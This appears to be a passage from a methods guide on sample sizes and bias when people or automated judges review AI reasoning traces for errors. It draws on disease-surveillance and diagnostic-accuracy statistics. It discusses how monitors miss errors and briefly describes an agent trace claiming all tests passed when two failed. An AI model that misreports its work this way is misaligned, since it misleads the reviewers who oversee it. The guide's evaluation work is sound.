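In the CrossTrace example, the upper bound on traces with a fabricated step doubled if the annotator had a 50% chance of noticing one. A developer can make the same correction for reviewers of any sensitivity, but must first measure that sensitivity in a separate detection study, where reviewers read traces the developer already knows to be valid or invalid. The study draws two samples, one of invalid traces and one of reviewers, and either can be too small.

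### Correcting the bound for missed errors

Suppose a share p of all traces is invalid and reviewers catch each invalid trace with probability Se. A randomly drawn trace then leads to a correct flag with probability Se × p, and the chance that n traces lead to none is (1 − Se × p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = (1 − 0.05^(1/n)) / Se, or about 3 / (n × Se).

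The bound on the share of invalid traces is the earlier bound divided by the sensitivity. A clean trace here is one in which the review found no error, whether or not it contains one. If reviewers catch 70% of invalid traces, 299 clean traces support a bound of 1.4% rather than 1%. To claim 1%, the developer needs 427 clean traces.

| Share of invalid traces that reviewers catch | Clean traces for a 1% bound |
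|---|---|
| 100% | 299 |
| 90% | 332 |
| 70% | 427 |
| 50% | 598 |
| 20% | 1,497 |
| 1% | 29,956 |
| 0% | no number is enough |

Veterinary scientists use this formula to show that a region is free of an animal disease, and AusVet's *Important formulae for surveillance* lists it. The earliest methods assumed a perfect test, and later ones allowed for missed infections (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024, *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches*). One survey for the fox tapeworm aimed for a 95% chance of finding the parasite if 1% of animals carried it. The test was thought to detect 78% of infections, so the survey needed 383 animals. According to *Assessment of Echinococcus multilocularis surveillance reports submitted in 2017*, the European Food Safety Authority also tried a worst case of 76%, which raised the number to 393. The survey had collected 696 animals,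 which was enough in either case.

Larger samples stop helping as sensitivity approaches zero. If reviewers catch only 1% of invalid traces and find no errors in a sample of 299, the upper bound on the share of invalid traces is still 99.7%.

The sensitivity in the formula is an average over the errors the model actually makes, so reviewers can have high sensitivity and still miss every error of one kind. For example, a reviewer who checks only the arithmetic would never object to a trace that adds counts of unrelated things. Even if that reviewer found no errors in a million traces, the result would put no upper limit on how common such errors are.

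### Clearing up false alarms

The formula counts only correct flags, so it assumes that somebody investigates every flag and dismisses the false ones. Meletis and colleagues explain that disease surveillance usually treats specificity as perfect because, when an infection is rare or absent, officials follow up each positive result until they confirm it or rule it out.

For traces, rechecking the flagged ones adds modest work. Reviewers with a specificity of 95% would wrongly flag about 21 of 427 valid traces, and someone would have to examine those 21 closely. Without that second check, even a perfect model would almost always finish the review with at least one flag.

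The person who takes a second look at flagged traces can also dismiss real errors. USDA APHIS, the US agriculture department's animal-health service, warns that a testing protocol with near-perfect specificity loses sensitivity, and that the sample size has to allow for this. Suppose reviewers catch 70% of invalid traces and the second person dismisses a fifth of their correct flags. The whole process then catches 56%, so a 1% bound requires 534 clean traces instead of 427.

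A developer could instead leave the flags unresolved and pass the model if there are few enough of them, but this would mean reading thousands more traces, which is much more work than examining a few dozen flagged ones. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints*, which deals with tapeworm infections in people, shows how large the sample must be. It considers a test with 94% sensitivity and 96% specificity, and a rule meant to give 99% confidence that fewer than 1% of people are infected. With 500 people tested, a region with no infections would pass only 15.1% of the time. Even with 5,000 people, it would pass 79.8% of the time.

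### How many invalid traces a detection study needs

The standard way to plan a study of sensitivity comes from Buderer, who published it in 1996, and *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity* sets out the formulas. The calculation has two steps. The first finds how many invalid traces will estimate sensitivity to within a margin d, and the second finds how many traces the developer must draw to get that many:

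invalid traces = 1.96² × Se(1 − Se) / d²

total traces = invalid traces / p

The first line is the earlier formula for estimating a rate, applied to invalid traces alone. If the developer expects a sensitivity of 90% and wants to estimate it to within five percentage points, the study needs 139 invalid traces. If 2% of the model's traces are invalid, the developer needs to draw 6,950 at random and determine whether each is valid. If half are invalid, 278 traces are enough. The physics solutions that Yeadon and colleagues collected include 107 invalid traces, enough to measure a sensitivity of 90% to within about 5.7 points.

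The corresponding formula for specificity uses valid traces, which are usually plentiful. Measuring a specificity of 95% to within five points takes 73 of them. Measuring sensitivity can require a much larger sample. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* assumed that 10% of participants would have each infection, and calculated that it needed 1,383 participants for sensitivity but only 82 for specificity. It also reported that the figure of 1,463 in its study protocol could not be reproduced from the protocol's stated assumptions.

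Many studies don't explain how their sample size was chosen. In *Accuracy of Tests for Diagnosis of Animal Tuberculosis*, Gomez-Buendia, Pozo and colleagues (2023) found that only three of 25 studies did.

The figure of 139 is optimistic. A random draw of 6,950 traces contains 139 invalid ones only on average, so the developer has a roughly even chance of getting fewer. A 90% chance of getting at least 139 requires about 7,700 traces. The formula also relies on the bell curve, which fits poorly when sensitivity is high. *G6PD testing in support of treatment and elimination of malaria* requires 158 positive cases rather than 139 for the same sensitivity and precision, which is about the number needed for an exact interval.

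Finally, the formula requires a guess at the share of invalid traces that reviewers catch, which is what the study is meant to measure. If that share is 70%, a margin of five points requires 323 invalid traces, and at 50% it requires 385. A developer who can't estimate the share should plan for 385, or about 19,250 random traces if 2% are invalid. Greater precision quickly becomes impractical. For a sensitivity of 50% and a prevalence of 5%, the tables in *An Elaboration on Sample Size Planning* list 8,040 subjects for an interval ten points wide and 31,480 for one five points wide.

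Most developers will therefore assemble a set rich in invalid traces instead of waiting for them to turn up. This saves a lot of reading, but the measured detection rate applies to the model's everyday errors only if the errors in the set are about as hard to spot.

### A pass-or-fail test for reviewers

A developer may only need assurance that sensitivity is high enough, not a precise estimate of it. If reviewers catch all 59 invalid traces in a test, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that their sensitivity is at least 95%, because reviewers who catch 95% of invalid traces would catch all 59 only 4.8% of the time (0.95⁵⁹). The test also has to include valid traces to check specificity, because a reviewer who flagged every trace would catch all 59 too.

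This is the zero-failure rule applied to reviewers, and good reviewers often fail it. A reviewer with a true sensitivity of 99% passes only 55% of the time. A test that uses 93 invalid traces and allows one miss raises that to 76% and supports an equally strong claim.

The sensitivity estimate then goes back into the bound on the invalid rate. Both parts of that calculation now come from samples, so both can be wrong. A simple and safe method splits the 5% chance of error equally between them. The developer first calculates a lower bound on sensitivity with a 2.5% chance of error, then puts it into the formula for the invalid rate, which uses the other 2.5%.

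| Invalid traces caught in the detection study | Lower bound on sensitivity | Clean traces for a 1% bound on the invalid rate |
|---|---|---|
| 59 of 59 | 94% | 391 |
| 125 of 139 | 84% | about 440 |
| 80 of 100 | 71% | about 520 |
| 7 of 10 | 35% | about 1,060 |

The last row shows how a very small detection study increases the number of clean traces required. If the developer knew that sensitivity was exactly 70%, 427 clean traces would be enough. But catching seven out of ten invalid traces is also compatible with a sensitivity of 35%, which more than doubles the number required.

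### Reviewers are also a sample

Reviewers can differ in sensitivity, which we have so far treated as a single number. In *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms* (Molins, Macià and colleagues, 2008), 28 radiologists read the same 200 mammograms, 30 of them from women with breast cancer. Average sensitivity was 84%, but individual radiologists ranged from 63% to 97%. Specificity averaged 64% and ranged from 34% to 85%.

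Some of that spread is chance, because with only 30 cancers to find, equally skilled radiologists could easily differ by 20 points or more in sensitivity. Chance explains less of the spread in specificity, which was measured on 170 women without cancer. If every radiologist had the same 64% specificity, chance would spread the results over roughly 57% to 71%. The actual range is more than three times as wide, so the radiologists must have differed in how readily they called a mammogram suspicious.

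Similar differences among trace reviewers would change how many clean traces a developer needs to claim that at most 1% of traces are invalid. The developer would need 308 if reviewers catch 97% of invalid traces and 475 if they catch 63%.

Reading more traces does not remove the uncertainty caused by differences between reviewers. Let σ be the standard deviation of true sensitivity among all potential reviewers. The average sensitivity of R reviewers then has a standard error of at least σ/√R, however many traces each of them reads. If σ were eight percentage points, for example, the 95% margin of error on average sensitivity, even with unlimited traces, would be about 20 points with three reviewers, 10 with five and 6 with ten. These margins are wide partly because the developer also has to estimate σ from the same few reviewers.

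Radiologists deal with this through multi-reader, multi-case studies, in which several readers interpret the same cases and the analysis treats readers and cases as samples. As an example, Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, compare two ways of presenting MRI scans of patients who may have a tear in the aorta. They measure performance by the chance that a reader rates a random patient with a tear as more suspicious than a random patient without one. With three readers, even 2,000 patients are not enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 in this measure. Five readers need 213 patients, six need 170 and eight need 134.

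These numbers apply to a comparison of two techniques and do not transfer directly to traces, but they show how adding readers reduces the number of cases needed. Five readers with 213 patients and eight readers with 134 both produce about 1,070 readings per technique, but the eight readers need only about 53 patients with a tear instead of 84. Invalid traces are also scarce and take a lot of work to confirm, so a developer who has too few confirmed ones can partly compensate by recruiting more reviewers.

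The required number also depends on which readers the claim covers. If Hillis and Schartz want a conclusion only about the five readers in the study, they need 126 patients rather than 213, because differences between those readers and others no longer matter. A trace review can also use a smaller sample if the people in the detection study are the ones who will read the model's traces. If the developer later hires other reviewers, the measured sensitivity may not apply to them. Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers, and preferably more, for any claim about readers in general. They complain that authors too often don't say which kind of claim they are making.

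### More traces or more verdicts per trace

With a fixed amount of reviewer time, a developer can get one verdict on each of many traces or several verdicts on each of fewer traces. The better choice depends on what the verdicts are for.

To bound the invalid rate, it is nearly always better to read more traces than to add a second reviewer to each one, because a second reviewer may raise detection only slightly. *Screening mammography* reports on 54,808 mammograms from Danish breast screening, each read by two radiologists. The first readers caught 65.6% of cancers, the second readers 61.6%, and the consensus of the two 72.0%. If the two readers had missed cancers independently and the consensus had kept every correct flag, they would have caught 87%. The actual gain was much smaller, probably because some cancers are hard for everyone to see and because discussion can overrule a reader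 who was right.

If trace reviewers had these sensitivities, a 1% bound would take 456 clean traces with one verdict each, or 415 with a consensus of two, which requires 830 verdicts. Even if the two reviewers were independent, the second would add more by reading different traces. Two independent reviewers who each catch a share Se of invalid traces together catch Se × (2 − Se), which is always less than twice Se, whereas giving the second reviewer different traces doubles the sample. A second verdict is worth the time mainly for traces that someone has flagged, or when the developer has no more traces to read.

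The case for collecting more verdicts per trace is stronger in a detection study, because the developer has already done the work of establishing which traces are invalid, and having several people read the same ones shows how much reviewers differ.

A machine-learning study of subjective questions, such as whether a comment is offensive, supports collecting more verdicts per item. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, found that for many common measures even five to ten ratings per item are too few to compare two models reliably. With a fixed budget, as many as 100 ratings per item could give more reproducible results than spreading the ratings over more items. But the study treated the whole range of human answers as the truth. Whether a step in a proof follows from the previous one usually has a single right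 answer, so the finding may not apply to checking proofs.

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) show in *Forest vs Tree* how much this difference matters. They simulated two models, one that answered as human raters do and one with added noise, fitted the simulations to five real sets of ratings, and looked for the smallest number of ratings that would reveal which model was better. For every set, at least one measure gave a reliable answer with 1,000 ratings or fewer, usually with more than ten per item. The measures that benefited from so many ratings per item compared the full spread of opinion. When the researchers scored models by agreement with the majority verdict, one or two ratings per item worked best in four of the five sets. The fifth set, which had 12 answer categories, did best with 100 per item.

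One of their simulations divided 2,500 ratings among different numbers of items, using data resembling a collection of toxic comments. The better model got the higher accuracy score 86% of the time with one rating on each of 2,500 items, 65% of the time with ten ratings on each of 250 items, and 41% of the time with 100 ratings on each of 25 items. In *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), two of the researchers likewise recommend collecting more items to measure agreement with a majority and more raters to capture the range of opinion.

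A review of validity is closer to the majority case, so these results support collecting one verdict on each of many traces. The exception is traces where competent reviewers disagree about what counts as an error, such as a false statement in an approach the model later abandons. More verdicts per trace would show how often reviewers disagree, but a clearer rule would prevent many of these disagreements.

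The early simulations also treated every rating as if it came from a different person. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, dropped that assumption. Raters in the toxicity data had judged comments in batches of 20. When the simulation kept those batches together, the number of ratings needed to tell two models apart by accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500, although one rating per item was still the best choice. A trace review that gives each reviewer a long batch has the same problem, because one careless reviewer can affect hundreds of verdicts. Spreading the traces over more reviewers reduces this risk, and recording who gave each verdict lets the developer measure it.

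General advice about sample size can also mislead when invalid traces are rare. *AltRA-Test* (2026), a method for deciding whether a language model can replace human annotators, recommends at least 100 items. When panels of three people supply the human verdicts, models that pass its test with 300 items usually pass with about 100. A sample of 100 may be enough to measure general agreement with people, but if 2% of traces are invalid, a random sample of that size contains two invalid traces on average and none 13% of the time. It therefore provides almost no evidence about whether a reviewer or a model would catch invalid traces.

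## Which traces are reviewed: spectrum bias and verification bias

A developer who assembles invalid traces for a detection study also decides how hard the errors will be to catch. Reviewers who catch 95% of the errors in one set may catch only half of those in another. Medical researchers have discussed this problem since 1978, when Ransohoff and Feinstein observed that a study can misrepresent how a test performs in practice if it includes too narrow a range of people with or without the disease. Later writers called this problem spectrum bias.

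### Clear cases and borderline cases

*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) gives the example of a pregnancy test evaluated in an antenatal clinic. Nearly every woman there is either definitely pregnant or a friend or relative who very probably isn't. The test would look more accurate there than in the wider community, where some women are in the first weeks of pregnancy. The same thing happens with any condition that comes in degrees. Small measurement errors change the result only for people near the line between sick and healthy, so a study that leaves those people out overstates the test's accuracy.

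Sensitivity depends on how advanced the disease is among the sick, and specificity depends on what the other patients have instead. Kohn, Carpenter and Newman (2013), in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, illustrate the second point with a blood test for acute heart failure in breathless patients. Of the 842 patients without acute heart failure, 72 had a chronically weak heart but were breathless for some other reason, such as bronchitis. Their results tended to be high, which made them easy to mistake for patients with acute heart failure. Specificity was 76% with these patients included and would have been about 82% without them. Similarly, a valid trace can look wrong, as when a correct proof takes an unusual route. If all the valid traces in a detection study are tidy textbook solutions, the study will understate how often reviewers raise false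 alarms.

A test's accuracy can differ greatly between groups. In *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, Elie and Coste (2008) analysed smear tests for cervical disease in 1,781 women, all of whom also had the more thorough reference examination. The smear had a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 94% among women attending routine screening, but 93% and 60% among women referred to a clinic after an earlier abnormal smear. The combined sensitivity was about 88%, because 285 of the 355 women with disease came from the referral clinics. Anyone who relied on that figure for routine screening would expect the smear to miss about 12% of cases, when it would actually miss 30%.

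Some researchers dislike the word "bias" here because nobody in that study measured anything wrongly. Mulherin and Miller proposed "spectrum effect" in 2002 for the variation between groups, and Usher-Smith and colleagues also prefer that term. Elie and Coste call any difference in sensitivity or specificity an effect, and call it bias only when the likelihood ratios differ as well. The positive likelihood ratio, Se / (1 − Sp), is the factor by which a positive result multiplies the odds of disease. It was 12.3 in screening and 2.3 in the referral clinics, so a doctor who used the wrong one would badly misjudge a patient's risk. For traces, it is simplest to say that detection rates vary between kinds of error, and that bias arises when a developer measures those rates on one mix of errors and makes a claim about another mix.

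### How much accuracy studies exaggerate

To find out how much the choice of patients matters, researchers gather many studies of the same test and compare those that have a particular flaw with those that don't. They usually measure accuracy by the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds that a sick person tests positive divided by the odds that a healthy person does:

diagnostic odds ratio = [Se / (1 − Se)] / [(1 − Sp) / Sp].

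Pavlou and colleagues summarize two such comparisons, one led by Lijmer in 1999 and the other by Rutjes in 2006. Lijmer's team examined 184 studies of 218 tests. Some used a case-control design, in which investigators recruit people known to be sick and, separately, people known to be healthy. The case-control studies reported diagnostic odds ratios that were on average 3.0 times as high as those from studies that recruited ordinary patients (95% interval 2.0 to 4.5).

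Rutjes's team examined 487 studies from 31 meta-analyses. Studies that compared severe cases with healthy controls had odds ratios 4.9 times as high, but the confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 37.3 because only five studies, covering two tests, used this design. The exaggeration was severe for a test for bacterial infection and much smaller for a questionnaire about alcohol. The threefold figure therefore has much better support than the fivefold one.

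A threefold increase in an odds ratio is easier to picture as a change in sensitivity. Suppose reviewers actually catch 70% of invalid traces, which is odds of 7 to 3. If specificity stays the same, tripling the odds ratio raises those odds to 7 to 1, or a sensitivity of 87.5%. A developer who believed the higher figure would think that 341 clean traces were enough to put the invalid rate below 1%, when that claim requires 427. The 341 traces would support a bound of only 1.25%. Nobody knows whether trace studies exaggerate reviewers' accuracy by this much.

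The medical evidence is mixed. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis*, a meta-analysis of a genetic test, repeated its calculation without the four studies that had recruited controls not suspected of having the disease. Sensitivity in the remaining studies was 80% and specificity 99%, about the same as before. But only five studies remained, and the interval for sensitivity ran from 59% to 92%, so a sizeable difference could have gone undetected. A broader review, *A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation* (2013), found consistent evidence that case-control designs and the severity of disease affect measured accuracy. The effects it reported were generally stronger for sensitivity than for specificity, and the bound on the invalid rate depends on sensitivity.

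Investigators can also make a test look better by leaving out unclear cases. Kohn and colleagues compare three studies of emergency doctors who used ultrasound to look for blood clots in the leg. Two of them, with 146 patients in all, recruited whoever was convenient and may have dropped unclear scans. They reported a sensitivity of 100%. The third enrolled 183 patients in the order they arrived, required a yes or no answer for every scan, and found a sensitivity of 70%. A developer who removes every trace that annotators found ambiguous risks inflating the test's measured accuracy in the same way.

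### What makes errors in traces easy or hard to find

The quickest way to obtain invalid traces is to plant errors in valid ones. The developer then knows where each error is without paying anyone to find it. In *FINVERBENCH*, Panda (2026) planted errors in the published accounts of 43 large companies, changing single figures by 0.5% to 20%, and asked language models whether the accounts were still consistent. One model caught all 62 planted errors when the accounts showed exact figures. When Panda rounded the figures, as companies do in real reports, the same model caught 79%. It raised no false alarms in either version. Detection probably fell because rounding creates small mismatches of its own, which a planted error can resemble.

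Planted errors in reasoning traces can be easy to spot for a similar reason. If somebody changes a 7 to a 9 in the middle of a finished solution, the following lines still use the 7, and a reviewer can notice the mismatch without following the argument. When a model makes its own mistake, the later steps usually build on it and the text reads smoothly. In the salt-marsh puzzle, where the model added manatees to ilea, all the numbers agreed with each other. A developer can make planted errors more realistic by inserting the error and letting the model write the rest of the trace, but a person still chooses the error, and people tend to plant the kinds they already know about.

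Short mathematics problems are also convenient because reviewers can check every step and an answer key exists. When an AI agent carries out a long task, reviewers may not have time to check every step. If a trace has 500 steps, one of them wrong, and a reviewer checks 50 chosen at random, there is only a 10% chance that the wrong step is among them. Agents also refer to things outside the trace, such as the output of a program they ran. If the agent writes that all the tests passed and the reviewer can't see the output, careful reading won't reveal that two tests failed. Panda found the same problem in the accounts, where some planted errors were in lines that the models were never shown, and left those cases out of the scoring. That is fair to the models, but a sensitivity measured this way covers only errors that a reader could in principle detect.

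Some studies keep only traces that end in a correct answer, as Emmons and colleagues did when they measured readability. This changes both the number of errors and how hard they are to find. Of the 237 physics solutions that Yeadon and colleagues collected, 107 were invalid, including all 83 with a wrong final answer. Checking only the final answers against the key would catch those 83 (a sensitivity of 78%) with no false alarms, but would miss all 24 invalid traces that reached the right answer. Keeping only the traces with correct answers lowers the invalid rate from 45% to 16%, and reviewers can find the remaining errors only by following the argument. A study of the full collection would therefore be a poor measure of how well people find errors behind correct answers, while filtering would understate how often the model reasons badly.

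Difficult samples can also mislead, by making a reviewer or judge look worse than it is. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) tested an automated scorer that flagged unsupported claims in models' answers to questions about invented cities, films and scientists. The scorer caught 66% of the unsupported claims in a sample of 550 answers with extra difficult cases, and 97% in a sample of 288 balanced across models and prompts. Another language model, rather than people, determined which claims were unsupported in both samples, and these were answers rather than reasoning traces, but the gap shows how much the choice of cases can change a result. Even within the balanced sample, the scorer wrongly flagged between 2.6% and 33.3% of sound answers depending on how the prompt was worded, although with only 48 answers per wording, some of that spread may be chance.

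The problem also arises in safety monitoring. A 2026 study by the UK AI Security Institute found that a monitor's measured miss rate depended strongly on the choice of test cases.

### Weighting the errors by how common they are

Suppose reviewers catch 95% of obvious errors, such as slips in arithmetic, and 50% of subtle ones, such as adding quantities of different things. Their overall sensitivity is an average of the two rates, weighted by how common each kind of error is.

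| Share of errors that are obvious | Calculation | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.50 | 86% |
| 20% | 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.50 | 59% |

The reviewers are equally good in both rows. If a developer tests them on mostly obvious errors and finds that they catch 86%, 347 clean traces seem enough for a 1% bound. If the model's own errors are mostly subtle, those 347 traces support a bound of only about 1.5%.

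A better model can make this worse. Imagine that an older model makes 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones in some large number of traces, and that its successor makes only 5 obvious errors but still 20 subtle ones. Reviewers caught 86 of the older model's errors and missed 14. They will catch about 15 of the newer model's errors and miss about 10. The number of errors they find has fallen by 83%, but the number they miss has fallen by only 27%. A developer who still assumes a sensitivity of 86% will conclude that reviewers are missing two or three errors when they are missing ten. Real models may not improve in this pattern, but a developer who tests reviewers only on an old model's errors would not notice if they did. (What else can change after a new release is a matter for the section "From a reviewed sample to a safety claim".)

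The remedy is stratified sampling with reweighting. The developer divides errors into groups, called strata, collects enough of each to measure how often reviewers catch it, and then weights each rate by that group's share of the model's natural errors:

Se = w₁ × Se₁ + w₂ × Se₂ + …

where the weights w add up to 1. This lets a developer use an enriched set without accepting the set's proportions. For example, suppose reviewers see 100 obvious and 100 subtle errors and catch 95 and 50 of them. The raw sensitivity is 72.5%, which describes only this artificial half-and-half mix. If 80% of the model's natural errors are subtle, the reweighted figure is 59%, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points. The developer could have reduced the margin to about six points by using 20 obvious errors and 180 subtle ones, because the subtle errors carry most of the weight and reviewers' success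 on them is less predictable.

*Identifying and Avoiding Risk of Bias in Caries Diagnostic Studies* (Kühnisch, Janjic Rankovic and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar choice in research on tooth decay. Investigators can collect nearly equal numbers of healthy teeth, early decay and open cavities, which shows where a method is strong or weak, or they can match the proportions in the population. Many studies leave out the largest cavities. Leaving them out probably understates accuracy, because large cavities are easy to find, but it may be reasonable if the patients in question rarely have them. Kühnisch and colleagues add that nobody yet knows how much these strategies affect measured accuracy in their field.

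Reweighting requires the developer to know the natural mix of errors, which means finding some natural errors. If 2% of traces are invalid, a thorough check of 1,000 random traces will find about 20. If 16 of 20 are subtle, the true share of subtle errors could be anywhere from 56% to 94%. Overall sensitivity could then be anywhere from 53% to 70%, even if the two detection rates are known exactly.

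The check that supplies the weights also has to be more thorough than the review it assesses. If ordinary reviewers did this check, they would catch 19 of every 20 obvious errors but only 40 of every 80 subtle ones. Subtle errors would then seem to make up 68% of the total instead of 80%, and the reweighted sensitivity would be 64% instead of 59%. A developer who knows the two detection rates can correct for this by dividing each count by its rate, but this doesn't work for kinds of error that nobody ever catches, because their count is zero.

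Those errors are the main limit of the method. A stratum that is missing from the study has no measured detection rate, and usually no known weight, so a developer can only estimate a range for overall sensitivity. If the developer guesses that 10% of natural errors are of a missing kind, and reviewers catch 59% of the rest, overall sensitivity lies between 53% and 63%, depending on whether reviewers catch none or all of the missing kind. Reweighting also treats all errors in a stratum as equally hard to find, so it can't correct for planted subtle errors being easier to spot than natural subtle errors. Mulherin and Miller call stratification relatively simple and say that sample size is its main limitation, which is true for recorded characteristics such as a patient's age. The difficulty of an error in a trace is harder to record, because someone has to judge it. Subject, length and the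 presence of tool output are easier to use as strata, but they describe difficulty less directly.

### When people check only what a judge has flagged

A developer who samples traces at random can still introduce bias by choosing which of them people check. Suppose an automated judge screens 10,000 traces and flags 100, and people who read those 100 correctly find that 60 are invalid. The developer has learned that 60% of the flags are correct, but nothing about how many invalid traces the judge missed. Its sensitivity could be anywhere from 0.6%, if all 9,900 unflagged traces are invalid, to 100%, if none are.

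Medical researchers call this verification bias. It arises when a patient's chance of receiving the reference test depends on the result of the test under study. Kohn and colleagues describe an extreme case, a study of whether pain in the lower right abdomen indicates appendicitis in children. Surgeons settled the diagnosis by looking at the appendix, so the study included only the 1,366 children who had an operation. Surgeons rarely operated on a child without the pain, so most children who had neither the pain nor appendicitis went home and were left out of the study. Among the children included, 96% of those with appendicitis and 95% of those without it had the pain, which made the pain look useless as a sign.

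In the trace example, the developer can estimate how many invalid traces the judge misses by having people read some unflagged traces too. Suppose they read 500 chosen at random and find two invalid. Each of these misses represents about 20, because people read every flagged trace but only about one in 20 of the others. Pooling all 600 checked traces would ignore this difference and overstate the judge's sensitivity as 97%, since the judge flagged 60 of the 62 invalid traces found.

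Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. As *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains, it takes the proportion of people with the disease among those who had the reference test and uses it to estimate how many of the others have it. Statisticians do this separately for positive and negative results. For the traces, the steps are:

- Flagged: people checked all 100 and found 60 invalid, so there is nothing to estimate.
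- Unflagged: 2 of 500 were invalid, or 0.4%, so the 9,900 contain an estimated 39.6 invalid traces.
- Sensitivity: 60 / (60 + 39.6) = 60%.
- Specificity: 9,860.4 valid traces passed out of 9,900.4 valid traces in all, or 99.6%.

This is reweighting again, with the judge's verdict as the stratum, and it can change a result substantially. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, a simulation study, gives an invented example of 500 people screened for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy and 5 of those have cancer. Pavlou and colleagues report a real study of heart scans in which patients with abnormal results were more likely to have the definitive examination.

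| Example | Sensitivity, checked cases only | Sensitivity, corrected | Specificity, checked cases only | Specificity, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer screening (invented) | 91% | 57% | 58% | 91% |
| Heart scans | 98% | 65% | 13% | 67% |
| Traces (invented) | 97% | 60% | 93% | 99.6% |

Verification bias raises sensitivity and lowers specificity, so a single score that combines the two may not change at all. In the trace example, the diagnostic odds ratio is 373.5 both before and after the correction. This probably explains why Lijmer's and Rutjes's teams found almost no effect of incomplete checking. They measured accuracy by that ratio, which was 1.0 and 1.1 times as high in studies with incomplete checking as in the others.

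### How far to trust the correction

The corrected sensitivity of 60% is based on two invalid traces found among 500 unflagged ones. The exact 95% interval for 2 in 500 runs from 0.05% to 1.44%, so the 9,900 unflagged traces could include from about 5 to 142 misses, and sensitivity could be from about 30% to 93%. If people read 2,000 unflagged traces instead and found eight invalid, the estimate would be the same, but the range would narrow to between 44% and 78%.

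A review sample can contain no misses even when the judge has made some. If the judge misses 40 invalid traces, a random 500 of the unflagged ones will contain none of them about one time in eight, and the formula would then return a sensitivity of 100%. The simulation study likewise found the usual corrections for medical tests inadequate when false negatives are few. A developer who finds no misses should report a bound instead. Zero invalid traces in 500 means that at most 0.6% of the unflagged traces, or about 59, are invalid, so the judge's sensitivity is at least 50%.

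The correction also assumes that nothing except the judge's verdict affects which traces people check. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* points out that when doctors also refer patients based on other information, even the predictive values become unreliable. In the invented cancer example, the 40 people with normal scans who had a biopsy may have had worrying symptoms. If so, cancer is more common among them than among the other 360 with normal scans, and the corrected sensitivity of 57% is too low. Reviewers who choose unflagged traces because they look odd will cause the same error. If they choose short traces because these are quick to read, they will probably find too few misses and make the judge look too good.

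Developers can avoid verification bias more easily than doctors can. As Kühnisch and colleagues note, a dentist can't cut open a living patient's healthy tooth to prove that it is healthy. Few people with a normal scan would agree to a biopsy. Checking a trace that the judge passed harms nobody, so a developer can draw a random sample of unflagged traces and make sure that people check every one.

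People must also check the unflagged traces as carefully as the flagged ones. Otherwise the study has differential verification bias, which arises when a study checks positive and negative results with different reference tests. In the comparison by Lijmer's team, studies with this flaw had diagnostic odds ratios 2.2 times as high as the others. Kohn and colleagues illustrate it with a study of whether patients who can't straighten an injured elbow have a fracture. All 647 patients who couldn't straighten it had an X-ray. Of the 311 who could, 58 had an X-ray, and two of those had a fracture (3.4%). Doctors only followed up with the other 253 and found problems in three (1.2%). The 58 seem to have been a random sample, so about six fractures probably went unnoticed among the 253, and the study counted those patients as correctly cleared.

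Review teams may be tempted to have an expert work through every line of the flagged traces and have somebody else skim the unflagged ones. If skimming catches only half the invalid traces, reviewers will find an average of one among the 500 unflagged traces instead of two. The estimated number of misses then falls from 40 to 20, and the judge's sensitivity appears to be 75% instead of 60%. Mixing the flagged and unflagged traces, and not telling the experts which are which, helps keep the standard the same.

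If the judge gives each trace a score as well as a verdict, the developer can get a more precise estimate from the same amount of reading. Suppose 900 of the 9,900 unflagged traces scored just below the threshold for a flag, and 30 of the 40 misses are among them. Reading 200 of those 900 and 300 of the other 9,000, then weighting each group by its size, gives an estimate about as precise as reading 900 unflagged traces at random. The developer still has to read a good number of the traces that the judge scored as safest. They contain only ten of the 40 misses in this example but account for most of the remaining uncertainty, because each invalid trace found among them counts as 30 in the estimate.

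## Deciding what the correct verdict is

Every calculation so far has assumed that somebody knows which traces are invalid, but no single method can settle this for every trace. Computers can check some traces, and answer keys or panels of experts can help with others. Testing whether a trace is faithful requires experiments on the model itself. All of these methods sometimes mislabel traces, which distorts the measured accuracy of reviewers.

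### Proof checkers and replayed calculations

Nwadike and colleagues prefer mechanical checks wherever possible. A program can redo the arithmetic in a trace, test a puzzle solution against the puzzle's rules, or replay an agent's tool calls to see whether the results match those in the trace. Once built, such a check takes little effort to run and gives the same verdict every time. But it covers only part of the reasoning. An arithmetic check would pass the salt-marsh trace that added manatees to ilea, because the sums were right. Similarly, rerunning a program's tests shows whether they pass, but not whether the agent was right to conclude that the program is safe.

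A proof checker can also verify that each step follows from the earlier ones, but the proof has to be in a formal language such as Lean, and models usually reason in English. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) therefore asked models to prove about 17,800 theorems and to write each step in both English and Lean. The models never saw Lean's response, so they could not repair their mistakes, and the researchers did not have to plant any. When a step failed in Lean, the researchers labelled it and every later step incorrect. A second model read the error message and decided whether the mathematics was wrong or only the code. After filtering, the researchers had 10,634 proofs with 152,005 labelled steps and had paid no human annotators.

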